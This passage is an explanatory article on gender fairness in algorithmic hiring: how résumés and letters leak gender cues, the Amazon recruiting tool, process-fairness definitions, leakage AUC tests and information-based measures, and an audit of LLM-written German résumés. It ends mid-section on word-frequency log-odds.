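# Gender and process fairness in algorithmic hiring: measuring gendered language and blinding systems to gender cues

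## Hiring pipelines, gender cues and what a fair process means

Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to find, sort, score or choose job applicants. The software analyzes what applicants write or say about themselves in résumés, cover letters, questionnaires and recorded interviews. This material often contains signs of an applicant's gender even when nobody has stated it, and a program that ranks applicants can use those signs. Researchers judge these systems mainly on *outcome fairness* and *process fairness*. Outcome fairness concerns results, such as the shares of women and men who reach the shortlist. Process fairness concerns how a decision is made, including which information is used. The usual way to make the process fairer is *blinding*, which means withholding signs of gender from the person or program making the decision. Blinding is difficult because these signs appear throughout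 an application.

### The stages of hiring and the software in them

An employer advertises a job, collects applications, screens them, interviews the shortlisted applicants and chooses one. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska et al., 2025), a survey by computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers, describes tools for every stage of this pipeline. It also includes the evaluation of people already hired as a stage, because the results feed back into the earlier ones.

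Software influences who applies for a job, because programs help to write the advertisement and online platforms determine who sees it. Several studies in the survey found that platforms trying to get the most clicks or views for the money showed job advertisements to men and women according to gender stereotypes, even when the advertiser had designed a neutral campaign. Stereotypically male terms such as "leadership" can also make an advertisement less attractive to women.

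Once applications arrive, a parser extracts skills, dates and job titles from each résumé, and a *screening model* scores, ranks or shortlists the candidates. Some employers also use questionnaires, or games from which a model estimates competence, sometimes by comparing an applicant's play with that of current staff. The screening model may be a *large language model* (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can read, write and score application material on instruction. An employer can give it a résumé and a job description and ask it to rate the match, without first training a model on its own past hires.

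Employers are also automating interviews. In an asynchronous video interview, the applicant records answers to fixed questions, and a model infers personality or suitability from the words, the tone of voice and sometimes the face. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports a poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. The poll found that 52% of employers already used structured AI interviews, and 73% either used them or planned to start within a year. Greenhouse, which ran the poll, sells hiring software, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

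In the final selection stage, software runs background checks and estimates how likely a candidate is to accept a given salary. Records of how well the people hired perform and how long they stay later become training data for the next screening model. Women who meet discrimination or harassment at work may leave sooner, and a model that favours people who stay will then give lower scores to later applicants who resemble them.

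Most applicants get no further than screening. According to Greenhouse, three in 100 applications reach an interview. *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (Irish Times, 2026) gives a higher figure and attributes the vast majority of rejections to AI filtering. On either figure, a gender effect in screening reaches far more people than one in the last interview, and they may never learn that a program read their application.

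### Gender cues

A *gender cue* is anything in an application or interview from which someone could infer gender. Explicit cues state or nearly state it: a first name, a title such as "Ms", a pronoun in a reference, or a job title like "waitress".

A *proxy* is a feature other than gender that correlates with it, such as membership of a netball club or a degree from a women's college. Career gaps are also proxies, because women do more of the caring work and so have gaps more often. Employers often hold these gaps against applicants. Fabris and colleagues also list willingness to commute, since women tend to look for work within a smaller area. Unlike netball, a career gap or willingness to commute may bear on the job, at least in the employer's view, so deleting it may also remove job-related information.

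An applicant's style can also signal gender. Stereotypes associate *agency* (leadership, the pursuit of goals) with men and *communion* (warmth, care for others) with women, and an applicant's vocabulary can lean either way. Men also tend to rate themselves higher than women do, even when they have nothing to gain by it. In recorded speech, vocal timbre is a strong cue. Modesty makes a woman look less able, but human evaluators often penalise women who seem more assertive than the stereotype allows. A model trained on those evaluators' ratings may well repeat the penalty.

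The categories overlap. "Women's chess club captain" contains a gendered word, a hobby and a claim to leadership.

### The Amazon résumé tool

The standard example of a model that learned gender from words is Amazon's recruiting tool, a project the company began in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes the project, drawing on five people familiar with it. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The tool was meant to give applicants between one and five stars. The models were trained on ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men.

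By 2015 Amazon had realised that its models' ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models penalised résumés containing the word "women's" and downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills common among applicants, such as coding, and favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

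Dastin mentions no gender field among the inputs, but the models could learn to favor men without one. If most past applicants were men, and presumably most successful ones too, then terms that men use more often will tend to appear in successful applications. A skill that everybody lists doesn't help distinguish applicants, so the models give more weight to features that vary, including phrasing.

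Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found. Dastin's sources said the models could still sort people in other discriminatory ways, and the company disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The episode is good evidence that a model can pick up gender from a résumé's wording, but it does not show how many women lost a job because of the tool.

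### Fairness through unawareness

Amazon's experience counts against the appealing principle of *fairness through unawareness*. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines an algorithm as fair in this sense so long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes such as gender or race.

Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024), in *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, asked 575 full-time workers in the United States to imagine a job search in which the employer used a hiring algorithm. Participants read that the algorithm was blind to demographic characteristics ("unawareness"), that it followed one of two statistical fairness rules, or nothing about fairness. They saw the blind algorithm as the most procedurally fair, and reading about it made them more eager to apply. In earlier theoretical work, the same researchers had expected unawareness to signal a fair procedure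 less well than either statistical rule.

Removing the gender field may not blind a model to gender, mainly because the remaining data usually contain gender in other forms. Even faint traces can add up. Suppose an application holds 101 independent details, each of which points to the right gender only 55% of the time. A program that follows the majority will be right about 84% of the time. Real details overlap, so the gain is smaller in practice, but a long résumé contains so many that a model can often recover most of the missing gender information.

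Unawareness can also create unfairness where there was none. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of the car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and crash more. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and crash no more often than anyone else. An insurer that uses only colour therefore overcharges members of that group. A simple linear model that also receives race sets fairer prices, because it can correct for the part of the colour preference that race explains, leaving the part that reflects aggression. Career gaps could pose the same problem in hiring. If men's gaps more often reflect trouble at work and women's more often reflect childcare, a gender-blind model will treat both the same way.

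### Putting numbers on outcome and process

Fabris and colleagues sort the measures in use into five kinds of fairness:

- *Outcome fairness* compares how often each group gets the result it wants, such as an invitation to interview.
- *Accuracy fairness* compares how well the system predicts for each group, which is closer to the employer's concern than the applicant's.
- *Impact fairness* follows the consequences further, for instance to the pay of the jobs that a system matches women and men to.
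- *Representational fairness* deals with stereotypes in the material itself, above all in job advertisements.
- *Process fairness* deals with the procedure that leads to the decision.

Of the 21 measures in their overview, 13 belong to outcome fairness and three to process fairness.

The most familiar outcome measure is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If 50 of 200 men (25%) and 15 of 100 women (15%) reach the shortlist, the impact ratio for women is 15/25, or 0.6. A rule of thumb in American employment practice sets the threshold at 0.8. A ratio suits hiring better than a difference because selection rates are low. If 4% of men and 2% of women get an interview, the difference is only two percentage points, but men are twice as likely to get one.

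Process measures mostly depend on a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes. A *leakage classifier* learns to predict gender from application material. Its only purpose is to measure *gender leakage*, which is how predictable gender remains from material that does not state it. For example, the classifier might give each applicant a score, with a higher score meaning "more probably a woman". If three women score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two men score 0.6 and 0.2, then with a cut-off of 0.5 the classifier labels three of the five correctly.

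That count would change with the cut-off, so researchers prefer the *AUC* (area under the curve). Google's *Classification*, a teaching page for developers, explains it as the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The three women and two men make six woman-man pairs, and the woman has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

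### Three meanings of a fair process

The literature uses "process fairness" for at least three properties: public approval of the features used, absence of gender leakage, and decisions that stay the same when the gender cues change. A system can have some of these properties without the others.

The approval version comes from research on criminal justice. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), define the process fairness of a classifier as the share of people who consider every one of its features fair to use. Since people may change their minds on learning what a feature does, the definition has three forms:

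- *Feature-apriori fairness* counts the people who accept all the features without knowing how their use affects outcomes. If U is everyone surveyed and U_f the people who accept feature f, the score is |⋂ U_f| / |U|, with the intersection taken over all features in the classifier.
- *Feature-accuracy fairness* makes one change. For any feature that raises the classifier's accuracy, it counts the people who find the feature fair to use if it does so.
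- *Feature-disparity fairness* does the same for harm. For any feature that widens the disparity in outcomes between groups, it counts only the people who accept the feature even then.

*The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2016) reports a first survey in which 100 American online workers judged nine features for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Only 26% thought it fair to use gender. The share rose to 55% if gender made the prediction more accurate and fell to 24% if it increased racial disparity. A classifier's feature-apriori fairness cannot exceed the share of people who think it fair to use its least popular feature, so no classifier that uses gender can score above 0.26. The most accurate of the 512 possible classifiers was right 68% of the time and scored 0.12. One that used only the number of prior offences was right 63% of the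 time and scored 0.95.

These percentages do not apply to hiring, where people might judge gender differently. The likely reasons for such judgments are more applicable. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues name four: whether the person chose the attribute, how reliably it can be assessed, whether using it invades privacy, and whether it is relevant. A career gap spent nursing a parent is a poor criterion on grounds of choice, and perhaps privacy, regardless of what it predicts.

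Most work on hiring uses the leakage definition of process fairness. As Fabris and colleagues describe it, a decision is procedurally fair if a classifier can recover little about gender from the variables used to make it. An auditor can check this from the data alone, before anyone builds the screening model. But leakage shows only which gender cues a model could use, and the model may ignore them. Fabris and colleagues are unsure how far, if at all, a number can capture process fairness in hiring.

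The remaining version concerns the model's behaviour. A *swap test*, also called a correspondence experiment, changes only the gender cues in an application and compares the decisions. Kusner and colleagues define a stricter, related standard called *counterfactual fairness*, under which a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. A swap test typically changes Anna to Adam and leaves the rest of the application alone. Counterfactual fairness also takes into account what gender would have affected, such as a career gap that Anna took but Adam might not have, so it needs a causal model of how gender shapes a life. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor meets their standard if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not influence, directly or indirectly, but few lines of a résumé are certain to be free of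 gender's influence.

The three can diverge widely. Suppose a company receives applications from 100 women and 100 men for a bookkeeping job, and screens them with a program that reads only dates and rejects anyone with a career gap of more than a year. Forty of the women and ten of the men have such a gap.

The program passes a swap test on names, since changing them alters no decision, but it fails on leakage. Among random pairs of one woman and one man, only the woman has a gap in 36%, only the man has one in 6%, and the remaining 58% are ties, which count half. The AUC is therefore 0.36 + 0.29 = 0.65, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The program shortlists 60 women and 90 men, an impact ratio of 0.67. If a tester counts the gap itself as a gender cue and removes it from Anna's record, the decision flips and the program fails the swap test too, so the result of that test depends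 on which cues the tester counts as gendered.

Trained models can also have a fair process and unequal outcomes. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) reports an experiment that varied the weight on the sensitive attribute in a simple linear model, using biased data. At a weight of zero, the model scored at or near the maximum for process fairness, yet the two groups still received favourable decisions at different rates. The process score is based on feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a decision, and *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cautions that such a score depends on the attribution technique. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that classifiers with high process fairness also had high outcome fairness in their criminal-justice data. However, they measured outcomes by error rates, and two groups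 with similar error rates can have very different selection rates.

Suppose the company now drops the gap rule and shortlists everyone born in an even-numbered month. Birth month is almost unrelated to gender, so leakage is close to zero, name swaps change nothing and the impact ratio should be near 1, but almost nobody would approve of using birth month to select applicants.

Finally, the company has an LLM grade the cover letters. Of 100 people surveyed, 90 think it fair to judge applicants by their letters, which gives the cover letter a feature-apriori score of 0.9. But when a tester changes the signature from Anna to Adam, some of the grades go up. The respondents approved of the cover letter as a single feature, although it contains hundreds, including the applicant's name.

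## Measuring how much gender information an application contains

A gender leakage test needs only the application texts and each applicant's gender, so it works for résumés, cover letters and references. Its AUC depends heavily on where the gender labels come from, which applicants the tester compares and how capable the classifier is.

### The test step by step

1. Obtain a gender label for every applicant.
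2. Remove stated gender from the texts: names, email addresses, titles, pronouns and words such as "waitress".
3. Represent each text as a list of numbers that a classifier can use.
4. Train the classifier on most of the applicants, typically 80%, together with their gender labels.
5. Have the classifier score the remaining applicants, whose texts it has not seen.
6. Calculate the AUC of those scores and report how uncertain it is.

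Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, tested 8,992 letters for applicants to an American training programme in anesthesiology. To remove stated gender, they replaced names with placeholders and changed every male term to its female counterpart, so every applicant became "she". Before they changed the pronouns and titles, a classifier identified the gender of 99.9% of applicants correctly. Other testers should run the same check, because a low score is not evidence that gender information is absent if the classifier misses gender even when the text states it.

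A common way to represent text is *TF-IDF* (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which counts each word in a document and gives more weight to words that appear in few documents. In one version, the weight is the count multiplied by log(N/d) + 1, where N is the number of documents and d is the number containing the word. Among 1,200 résumés, a word that appears in all of them gets a weight of 1 per use, and a word that appears in only 12 gets 5.6. A classifier such as logistic regression then learns a coefficient for each word. To classify a new text, it multiplies each word's weight by its coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

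TF-IDF ignores word order. Neural language models use each word's context, but some accept only short texts. Alexander and colleagues set a limit of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and a classifier with such a limit cannot detect gender cues past that limit in a longer document.

Small test sets give unstable scores. With 50 women and 50 men, a classifier that has learned nothing will have an AUC between 0.39 and 0.61 about 95% of the time. With 1,000 of each, the range narrows to 0.475 to 0.525. To put a range around an actual score, a tester can use the *bootstrap*. The tester draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, allowing repeats, recalculates the AUC, and does this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If some people contributed several texts, the tester should draw people rather than texts.

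### Why accuracy can mislead

Many studies also report accuracy, the share of applicants whom the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy is hard to interpret when one gender is more common. In Alexander and colleagues' study, 69% of the letters were for men, so always answering "male" would have been 69% accurate. After they removed stated gender, their best classifier labeled only 63% of the letters correctly, though they describe this as well above chance.

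Averaging the accuracy for the two genders gives a better comparison. The classifier correctly identified 40% of the women and 74% of the men, an average of 57%, whereas always answering "male" gives 0% and 100%, an average of 50%. The letters therefore contained some gender information, but not much.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. When the researchers also masked words associated with one gender and retrained a larger classifier based on the language model Llama 2, its accuracy rose from 61% to 69%, but its average accuracy across the two genders fell from 56% to 50% because it now labelled everyone male. AUC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a cut-off or on the proportion of women in the test set.

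### Where the gender labels come from

The best gender labels come from applicants themselves, for example on an equal-opportunities form. When an employer doesn't have these, testers often infer gender from first names, which works well for some groups but badly for others.

*Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022) compared gender labels inferred from names with public transport customers' survey answers and found that 94% matched. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) found that five tools each agreed with a human coder at least 97% of the time for a mostly Western sample of political scientists. They also cite a survey by Lockhart and colleagues (2023) of 19,924 scholars who reported their own identities. The best gender tool in that survey mislabelled 43% of Chinese women, and errors were 3.5 times as common for women as for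 men. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) found, in data on 4.5 million scientists, that name-based tools were much less accurate on East Asian names in Latin letters than on Western ones. Many of those spellings are used by both women and men.

A tester cannot assume that an error rate from one population applies to another. According to *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), nobody can reasonably estimate the error in a new setting without asking people their gender. The paper also criticises assigning everyone who shares a name the most common gender for that name. If 60% of people called Miaoran are women, this always mislabels the other 40%.

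Wrong labels usually make leakage look smaller. If a share e of the women and the same share of the men have the wrong label, at random, and the groups are the same size, then

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (true AUC − 0.5).

With 10% of gender labels wrong, a true AUC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. The same errors make gaps in outcomes look smaller. If a model shortlists 30% of men and 18% of women, the true impact ratio is 0.60, but the measured rates are 28.8% and 19.2%, which give a ratio of 0.67. Pipal and colleagues found a similar effect with race among voters in North Carolina, where name-based labels understated the gap between white and black voters' rates of Democratic registration by 36% to 65%.

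Leaving out uncertain names can exclude some groups more than others. On 10,000 Chinese names, the tool Genderize.io labelled 79% and agreed with the majority gender for 70% of those. Claude Haiku 4.5, an LLM, labelled only 8% but agreed for 85% of them. The two tools did equally well on the names they both labelled, so the LLM's higher agreement came from skipping difficult names. A leakage test that keeps only the confident labels would therefore leave out most applicants with Chinese names. The transport study did not use a stricter confidence threshold because it would have disproportionately excluded women and riders of color.

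Name-based labels are appropriate for testing how a reader or a model responds to a name, because the tester needs to know which gender people associate with that name.

### Choosing whom to compare

A screening model normally ranks people who applied for the same job, so a leakage test should also compare applicants for the same job. Suppose a hospital receives 100 applications for a nursing job, 90 of them from women, and 100 for a maintenance job, 90 of them from men. A classifier that recognises only which job an application is for will predict gender with an AUC of 0.90 across all 200 applications, but only 0.5 within either job. A tester can instead calculate the AUC separately for each job and average the results, giving more weight to jobs with more applicants.

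Researchers can also match each man with a woman who has similar qualifications. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, required each pair to have the same degree level and field, similar skills, and no more than two years' difference in experience. The AUC fell only from 0.88 to 0.85, so most of the gender information in the résumés came from something other than these qualifications.

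Matching removes some gender information that a screening model would still receive. If women have fewer years of experience because they cared for children, matching on experience removes that difference from the leakage classifier's data but not from the model's. An auditor should therefore report results with and without matching. The unmatched score measures the gender information available to the model, and the matched score measures how much remains among similarly qualified candidates.

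### Training and test data

The same person must not appear in both the training data and the test data. If a woman sends almost the same résumé to five jobs, a classifier may memorise that the résumé mentioning beekeeping and a degree from Tartu belongs to a woman, and then label her other applications correctly without having learned anything about how women and men write. The same precaution applies when researchers produce many versions of one profile under different names, since the classifier could learn that profile's peculiarities. Alexander and colleagues divided their letters at random. Applicants for medical training usually submit several letters, so letters about one person may have been in both sets, which could have raised the scores.

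The choice of classifier can affect the measured amount of gender information more than the choice of applicants does. On the same résumés, Parasurama and Sedoc measured an AUC of 0.75 with TF-IDF and logistic regression and 0.82 with a neural network that uses each word's context, so the simpler classifier had missed some of the gender information. A low score shows only that one classifier did not detect much. If the employer plans to screen with an LLM, the classifier used to measure leakage should be comparably capable.

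Larger models do not always find more gender information, however. On the letters of recommendation, Llama 2 did slightly worse than DistilBERT, a model about a hundredth of its size. A simple classifier's coefficients also show which words it relies on. A tester can run both a simple classifier and a larger model, and use the higher score as the estimate of leakage.

### Three measures of process fairness

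The AUC from a leakage test is one of three process-fairness measures that Fabris and colleagues found in research on hiring. In their notation, x is the applicant's information other than gender, s is gender, y is the past decision or rating that the screening model learns to predict, and ŷ is the model's prediction.

*Sensitive AUC* is the AUC of a classifier h that predicts gender from x:

sAUC = AUC(h(x)).

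It is the most widely used of the three. Fabris and colleagues list six studies that use it and one each for the other two. It sets no threshold for what counts as fair.

*Ground truth regression* looks for gender bias in the past decisions. Fabris and colleagues credit it to Parasurama, Sedoc and Ghose (2022), in *Gendered Information in Resumes and Hiring Bias*. For a yes-or-no decision such as a callback, with p as the probability of "yes", the tester fits

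log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + βₓx + βₛs

and reports βₛ. This coefficient shows how much gender still helps to predict the decision among applicants who are alike in x.

Suppose an employer called back 30% of the men who applied and 24% of the women. If s is 1 for women and 0 for men, and is the only predictor in the regression, βₛ is about −0.31, meaning women's odds of a callback were 26% lower than men's. If adding experience and skills brings βₛ close to zero, differences in experience and skills statistically account for the gap.

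The choice of x can hide bias or create the appearance of it. If recruiters marked women down for career gaps and x includes career gaps, the regression attributes the penalty to the gaps and βₛ may be close to zero. If x leaves out a qualification that more men have, βₛ may be negative even though the recruiters treated everyone alike. Strong leakage makes the estimate less reliable, because the regression can hardly separate the effect of gender from the effects of x when x predicts gender almost perfectly.

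Both of these measures are available before anyone trains a screening model. *Mutual information amplification* requires the model's predictions. It compares how much they reveal about gender with how much the past decisions revealed:

MIA = MI(ŷ, s) − MI(y, s).

Mutual information (MI) is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. For a yes-or-no decision with probability p of "yes", the uncertainty is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The mutual information between the decision and gender is the uncertainty about the decision for all applicants together, minus the average uncertainty once gender is known.

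In the example, the overall callback rate is 27%, and H(0.27) is 0.8415 bits. H(0.30) for men is 0.8813 bits and H(0.24) for women is 0.7950 bits, which average 0.8382 bits. The difference, about 0.0033 bits, is the amount of information the past callbacks carried about gender.

Suppose a model trained on these callbacks recommends 30% of men and 18% of women. The overall rate is 24%, with an uncertainty of 0.7950 bits, and the average uncertainty within the two groups is 0.7807 bits. The recommendations therefore contain about 0.0144 bits of information about gender, so the amplification is about 0.011 bits. By this measure the process is unfair, because the recommendations contain more information about gender than the callbacks used to train the model.

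The score of 0.0144 bits is small relative to the maximum of 1 bit for two equal groups, but the same change lowers the impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.6. The measure also does not show which group benefits. A model that recommended 18% of men and 30% of women would get the same score. A model that reproduced the old gap would score zero, however unfair the old decisions were.

Prediction errors can also distort the comparison. If a model recommended 27% of applicants by lottery, its recommendations would contain no information about gender and it would score −0.003, making it look fairer than the past decisions. *DPA* (2024), which measures bias amplification in image data, addresses this by randomly flipping some of the true labels before comparing them with a model's less accurate predictions. The result depends on which labels are flipped, so it repeats the flips and reports a confidence interval.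 *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) also recommends confidence intervals, but because a model's fairness can change from one training run to the next.

### An audit of German résumés written by LLMs

Applicants increasingly use LLMs to write their résumés, and an LLM may add gender information that the applicant did not provide. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, tested this in German. They started with 30 real profiles from Chemistree, a job-matching company. The profiles contained questionnaire answers about skills, education and preferences, but no names, ages or genders.

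The researchers combined every profile with each of 40 names, using 10 German and 10 Turkish names for each gender. Each male name had a female partner with the same surname, such as Daniel and Daniela Kuhn, and every applicant was 40 years old. Five models wrote a résumé for each of the 1,200 combinations: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and three sizes of Qwen3 (about 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters). The researchers instructed the models to fill in missing details realistically. Since each profile appeared equally often with male and female names, the answers themselves could not reveal gender.

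The team then removed the personal details and all mentions of the name. They also neutralized job titles, which usually have a male and a female form in German. *Beraterin* (female consultant) became *Berater*, while *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* (male and female specialist) both became *Fach-mann/-frau*. The researchers then used a logistic regression on TF-IDF weights to predict which résumés had been written for women. They repeated this with 30 random splits of the data, keeping all versions of a profile on the same side of each split.

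| Model | Accuracy | Mean AUC | Standard deviation of AUC | Words most consistently linked to women | Words most consistently linked to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.825 | 0.900 | 0.046 | Fachkraft | Fach-mann/-frau |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.034 | Fachkraft | Profi |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.670 | 0.754 | 0.038 | Fachkraft | Sport, ergebnisorientiert (results-oriented) |

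The other two Qwen models leaked less, with AUCs of 0.683 for 4B and 0.686 for 14B, so leakage did not simply increase with size. The name's origin (German or Turkish) was much harder to recover, with AUCs of 0.499 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.540 for Gemini and 0.503 for Qwen3-8B.

The classifiers could identify gender from very few words, about five on average for GPT-4o-mini and about seven for Gemini. *Fachkraft*, which also means "specialist", was among these words in all 30 runs for all three models in the table. The word applies equally to women and men, and German writers often choose it to avoid a gendered title, but the models tended to use it more for women. Comparisons with established lists of stereotypically masculine and feminine words showed no consistent difference.

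Leininger and colleagues conclude that the leakage comes mainly from subtle choices between neutral words rather than from openly gendered language. This may not be quite right for GPT-4o-mini, because the neutralization rule seems to have left some gendered wording distinguishable. The rule merged *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* into *Fach-mann/-frau* but kept *Fachkraft* separate. If the model mostly wrote *Fachmann* for men and *Fachkraft* for women, then *Fach-mann/-frau* mostly replaces *Fachmann* and still signals that the applicant is a man.

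Such a rule may achieve little. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of 100 résumés for men contain *Fachmann* and 5 of 100 for women contain *Fachfrau*. A classifier that uses only these two words has an AUC of 0.81. After the rule merges them, the AUC falls only to 0.775, because 60 of the 65 résumés with the merged term are men's. Replacing all three words with *Fachkraft* would remove this trace, but not necessarily the leakage from Gemini's résumés, where the most consistent male word was *Profi*.

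The standard deviations understate the uncertainty in the AUCs. Each test set contained only about six profiles, and the 30 test sets overlapped because all came from the same 30 profiles. The same 40 names appeared in training and testing, so the audit does not show how well the classifier would do with new names. The results come from small models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may choose their words differently. Still, the gap between 0.9 and 0.5 is far too large for these uncertainties to explain. An applicant can avoid this kind of leakage by leaving their name out of the prompt and adding it to the finished résumé.

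### Leakage, use and harm

A screening model may ignore gender cues even when a classifier can use them to predict gender with an AUC of 0.9. If an employer screens the German résumés with a program that counts only professional certificates, the choice between *Fachkraft* and *Fachmann* has no effect on its decisions. But a model trained on past hiring decisions might learn to prefer *Fachmann*. Leininger and colleagues therefore describe leakage as a precondition for bias rather than evidence of discrimination.

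Even a model that uses the signal does not necessarily harm women. It might favour them, or change scores too little to alter the shortlist. Finding out requires the model's decisions, which Alexander and colleagues, for instance, did not have for their letters. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) measured both the gender information in résumés and the hiring decisions. They created 4,000 variants of 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore by adding details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. LLMs could infer gender and ethnicity from these details, and in a separate measurement of hiring outcomes they favoured the details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. The hiring result, which comes from a form of swap test, is the evidence of unequal treatment.

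A low AUC can still hide applicants whose gender is easy to identify, because it is an average over all pairs of women and men. If 5% of women and no men mention a women's college, a classifier that uses only this detail has an AUC of 0.525, which is barely distinguishable from guessing even with 1,000 women and 1,000 men in the test set. Yet the classifier can identify every woman who mentions the college, and Amazon's tool penalised graduates of two women's colleges. An auditor should therefore check both the overall score and the applicants whom the classifier labels with most confidence.

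### Non-binary applicants

All of these tests divided applicants into women and men. Name-based tools return only those two labels, so every tool in the survey by Lockhart and colleagues misclassified all 139 non-binary respondents. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), which studied computer science faculty, combined names with other people's perceptions of gender. Its labels matched 794 of 811 self-reports, but the method could label someone non-binary only in the perception step, which is a poor substitute for asking the person.

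The measures can handle more than two groups. A tester can train one classifier to separate women from everyone else, another for men and a third for non-binary applicants, then report the highest AUC. Mutual information can be calculated for all the groups at once, without separate classifiers. *MIFair*, by Monnier, George and colleagues, uses it to assess fairness across several groups and across combinations of characteristics, such as gender and ethnicity.

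The main obstacle is the small number of non-binary applicants. Non-binary respondents made up 0.7% of the scholars in the survey. At that rate, a test set of 2,000 applicants would include about 14, and a classifier that had learned nothing about them could easily score anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65. Pooling several years of applications would help. Dropping non-binary applicants from the data, or assigning them to one of the two larger groups, simplifies the test, but the employer then can't tell how much their applications reveal about their gender.

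## Finding the words and details that reveal gender

A leakage test measures how much gender information a set of applications contains, but an employer who wants to reduce that information also needs to know which words reveal gender. Auditors can count words from a fixed list, compare how often women and men use each word, fit a sparse regression, or calculate attribution scores such as SHAP. The results often differ because a fixed list is based on stereotypes about women and men, while the other methods draw on the applicants' own texts.

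### Fixed word lists

In *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (2011), Gaucher, Friesen and Kay compiled a widely used list of gendered words from earlier inventories of agentic and communal words and of masculine and feminine traits. The list has 42 masculine words and 40 feminine ones, according to *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements* (2022). "Competitive", "ambitious" and "assertive" count as masculine, and "supportive", "compassionate" and "understanding" as feminine.

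A program counts the matches and divides by the number of words in the text, so a 400-word advertisement with six masculine words has a masculine score of 1.5%. It calculates the feminine score separately. The two scores were almost unrelated in 493 advertisements that Gaucher and colleagues analyzed (a correlation of 0.10), so a text with many masculine words does not necessarily have few feminine ones.

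A word list misses any cue that isn't on it. It also ignores context, so it may count "technical support" as feminine and "lead generation" as masculine, though neither phrase describes anyone's character. A tester also can't simply translate a list into another language. *Gender Bias Hidden Behind Chinese Word Embeddings* (2021) uses a list made for Chinese. Six linguists chose 466 adjectives that can describe people, and 116 respondents rated each one from 1 (female) to 5 (male). The average rating was on the male side for 304 adjectives and on the female side for 153.

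### The Gender Bias Score

Fabris and colleagues describe a *Gender Bias Score* (GBS) that combines the two counts for a job advertisement. If x_m is the number of stereotypically masculine words and x_f the number of feminine ones,

GBS = sign(x_m − x_f) × max{(x_m − x_f)/x_m, (x_f − x_m)/x_f}.

A positive score means that masculine words are more numerous, and a negative score means that feminine words are. Here is an invented advertisement:

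> We lead our market and want an ambitious colleague who enjoys competitive work. You will analyze sales data and support our regional teams.

Suppose the list codes "lead", "ambitious", "competitive" and "analyze" as masculine and "support" as feminine. The two fractions are 0.75 and −3. The larger is 0.75 and the sign is positive, so the GBS is 0.75.

When both counts are above zero, the size of the score is 1 minus the smaller count divided by the larger one. It therefore depends only on the ratio between them:

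| Masculine words | Feminine words | GBS |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 21 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 1, if the program skips the division by zero |
| 1 | 0 | 1, if the program skips the division by zero |
| 0 | 0 | undefined |

One more masculine word raises the GBS from 0 to 0.5 in a text with one masculine and one feminine word, but hardly changes it in a text with 20 of each. Small counts are normal. At the average rates in Gaucher and colleagues' 493 advertisements, a 300-word text has two or three masculine words and about two feminine ones. A tester should therefore report both counts and the text's length alongside the GBS, and decide in advance how to treat counts of zero.

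### Comparing word frequencies

A frequency comparison needs no word list. The tester counts every word in women's and men's applications and looks for the largest differences. The simplest measure is the logarithm of the ratio between a word's two counts. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) describes a related score that takes the absolute value, which shows how strongly a word is associated with one gender but not which one. Simple ratios fail when one count is zero, and rare words often have extreme ratios by chance.

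*Log-odds with a prior* reduces both problems by adding some imaginary text to each group, in which every word occurs at its usual rate. Let a and b be the number of times women and men use a word, and A and B the total number of words each group wrote. The imaginary text is P words long and contains the word p times. Then

δ = ln[(a + p)/(A + P − a − p)] − ln[(b + p)/(B + P − b − p)].

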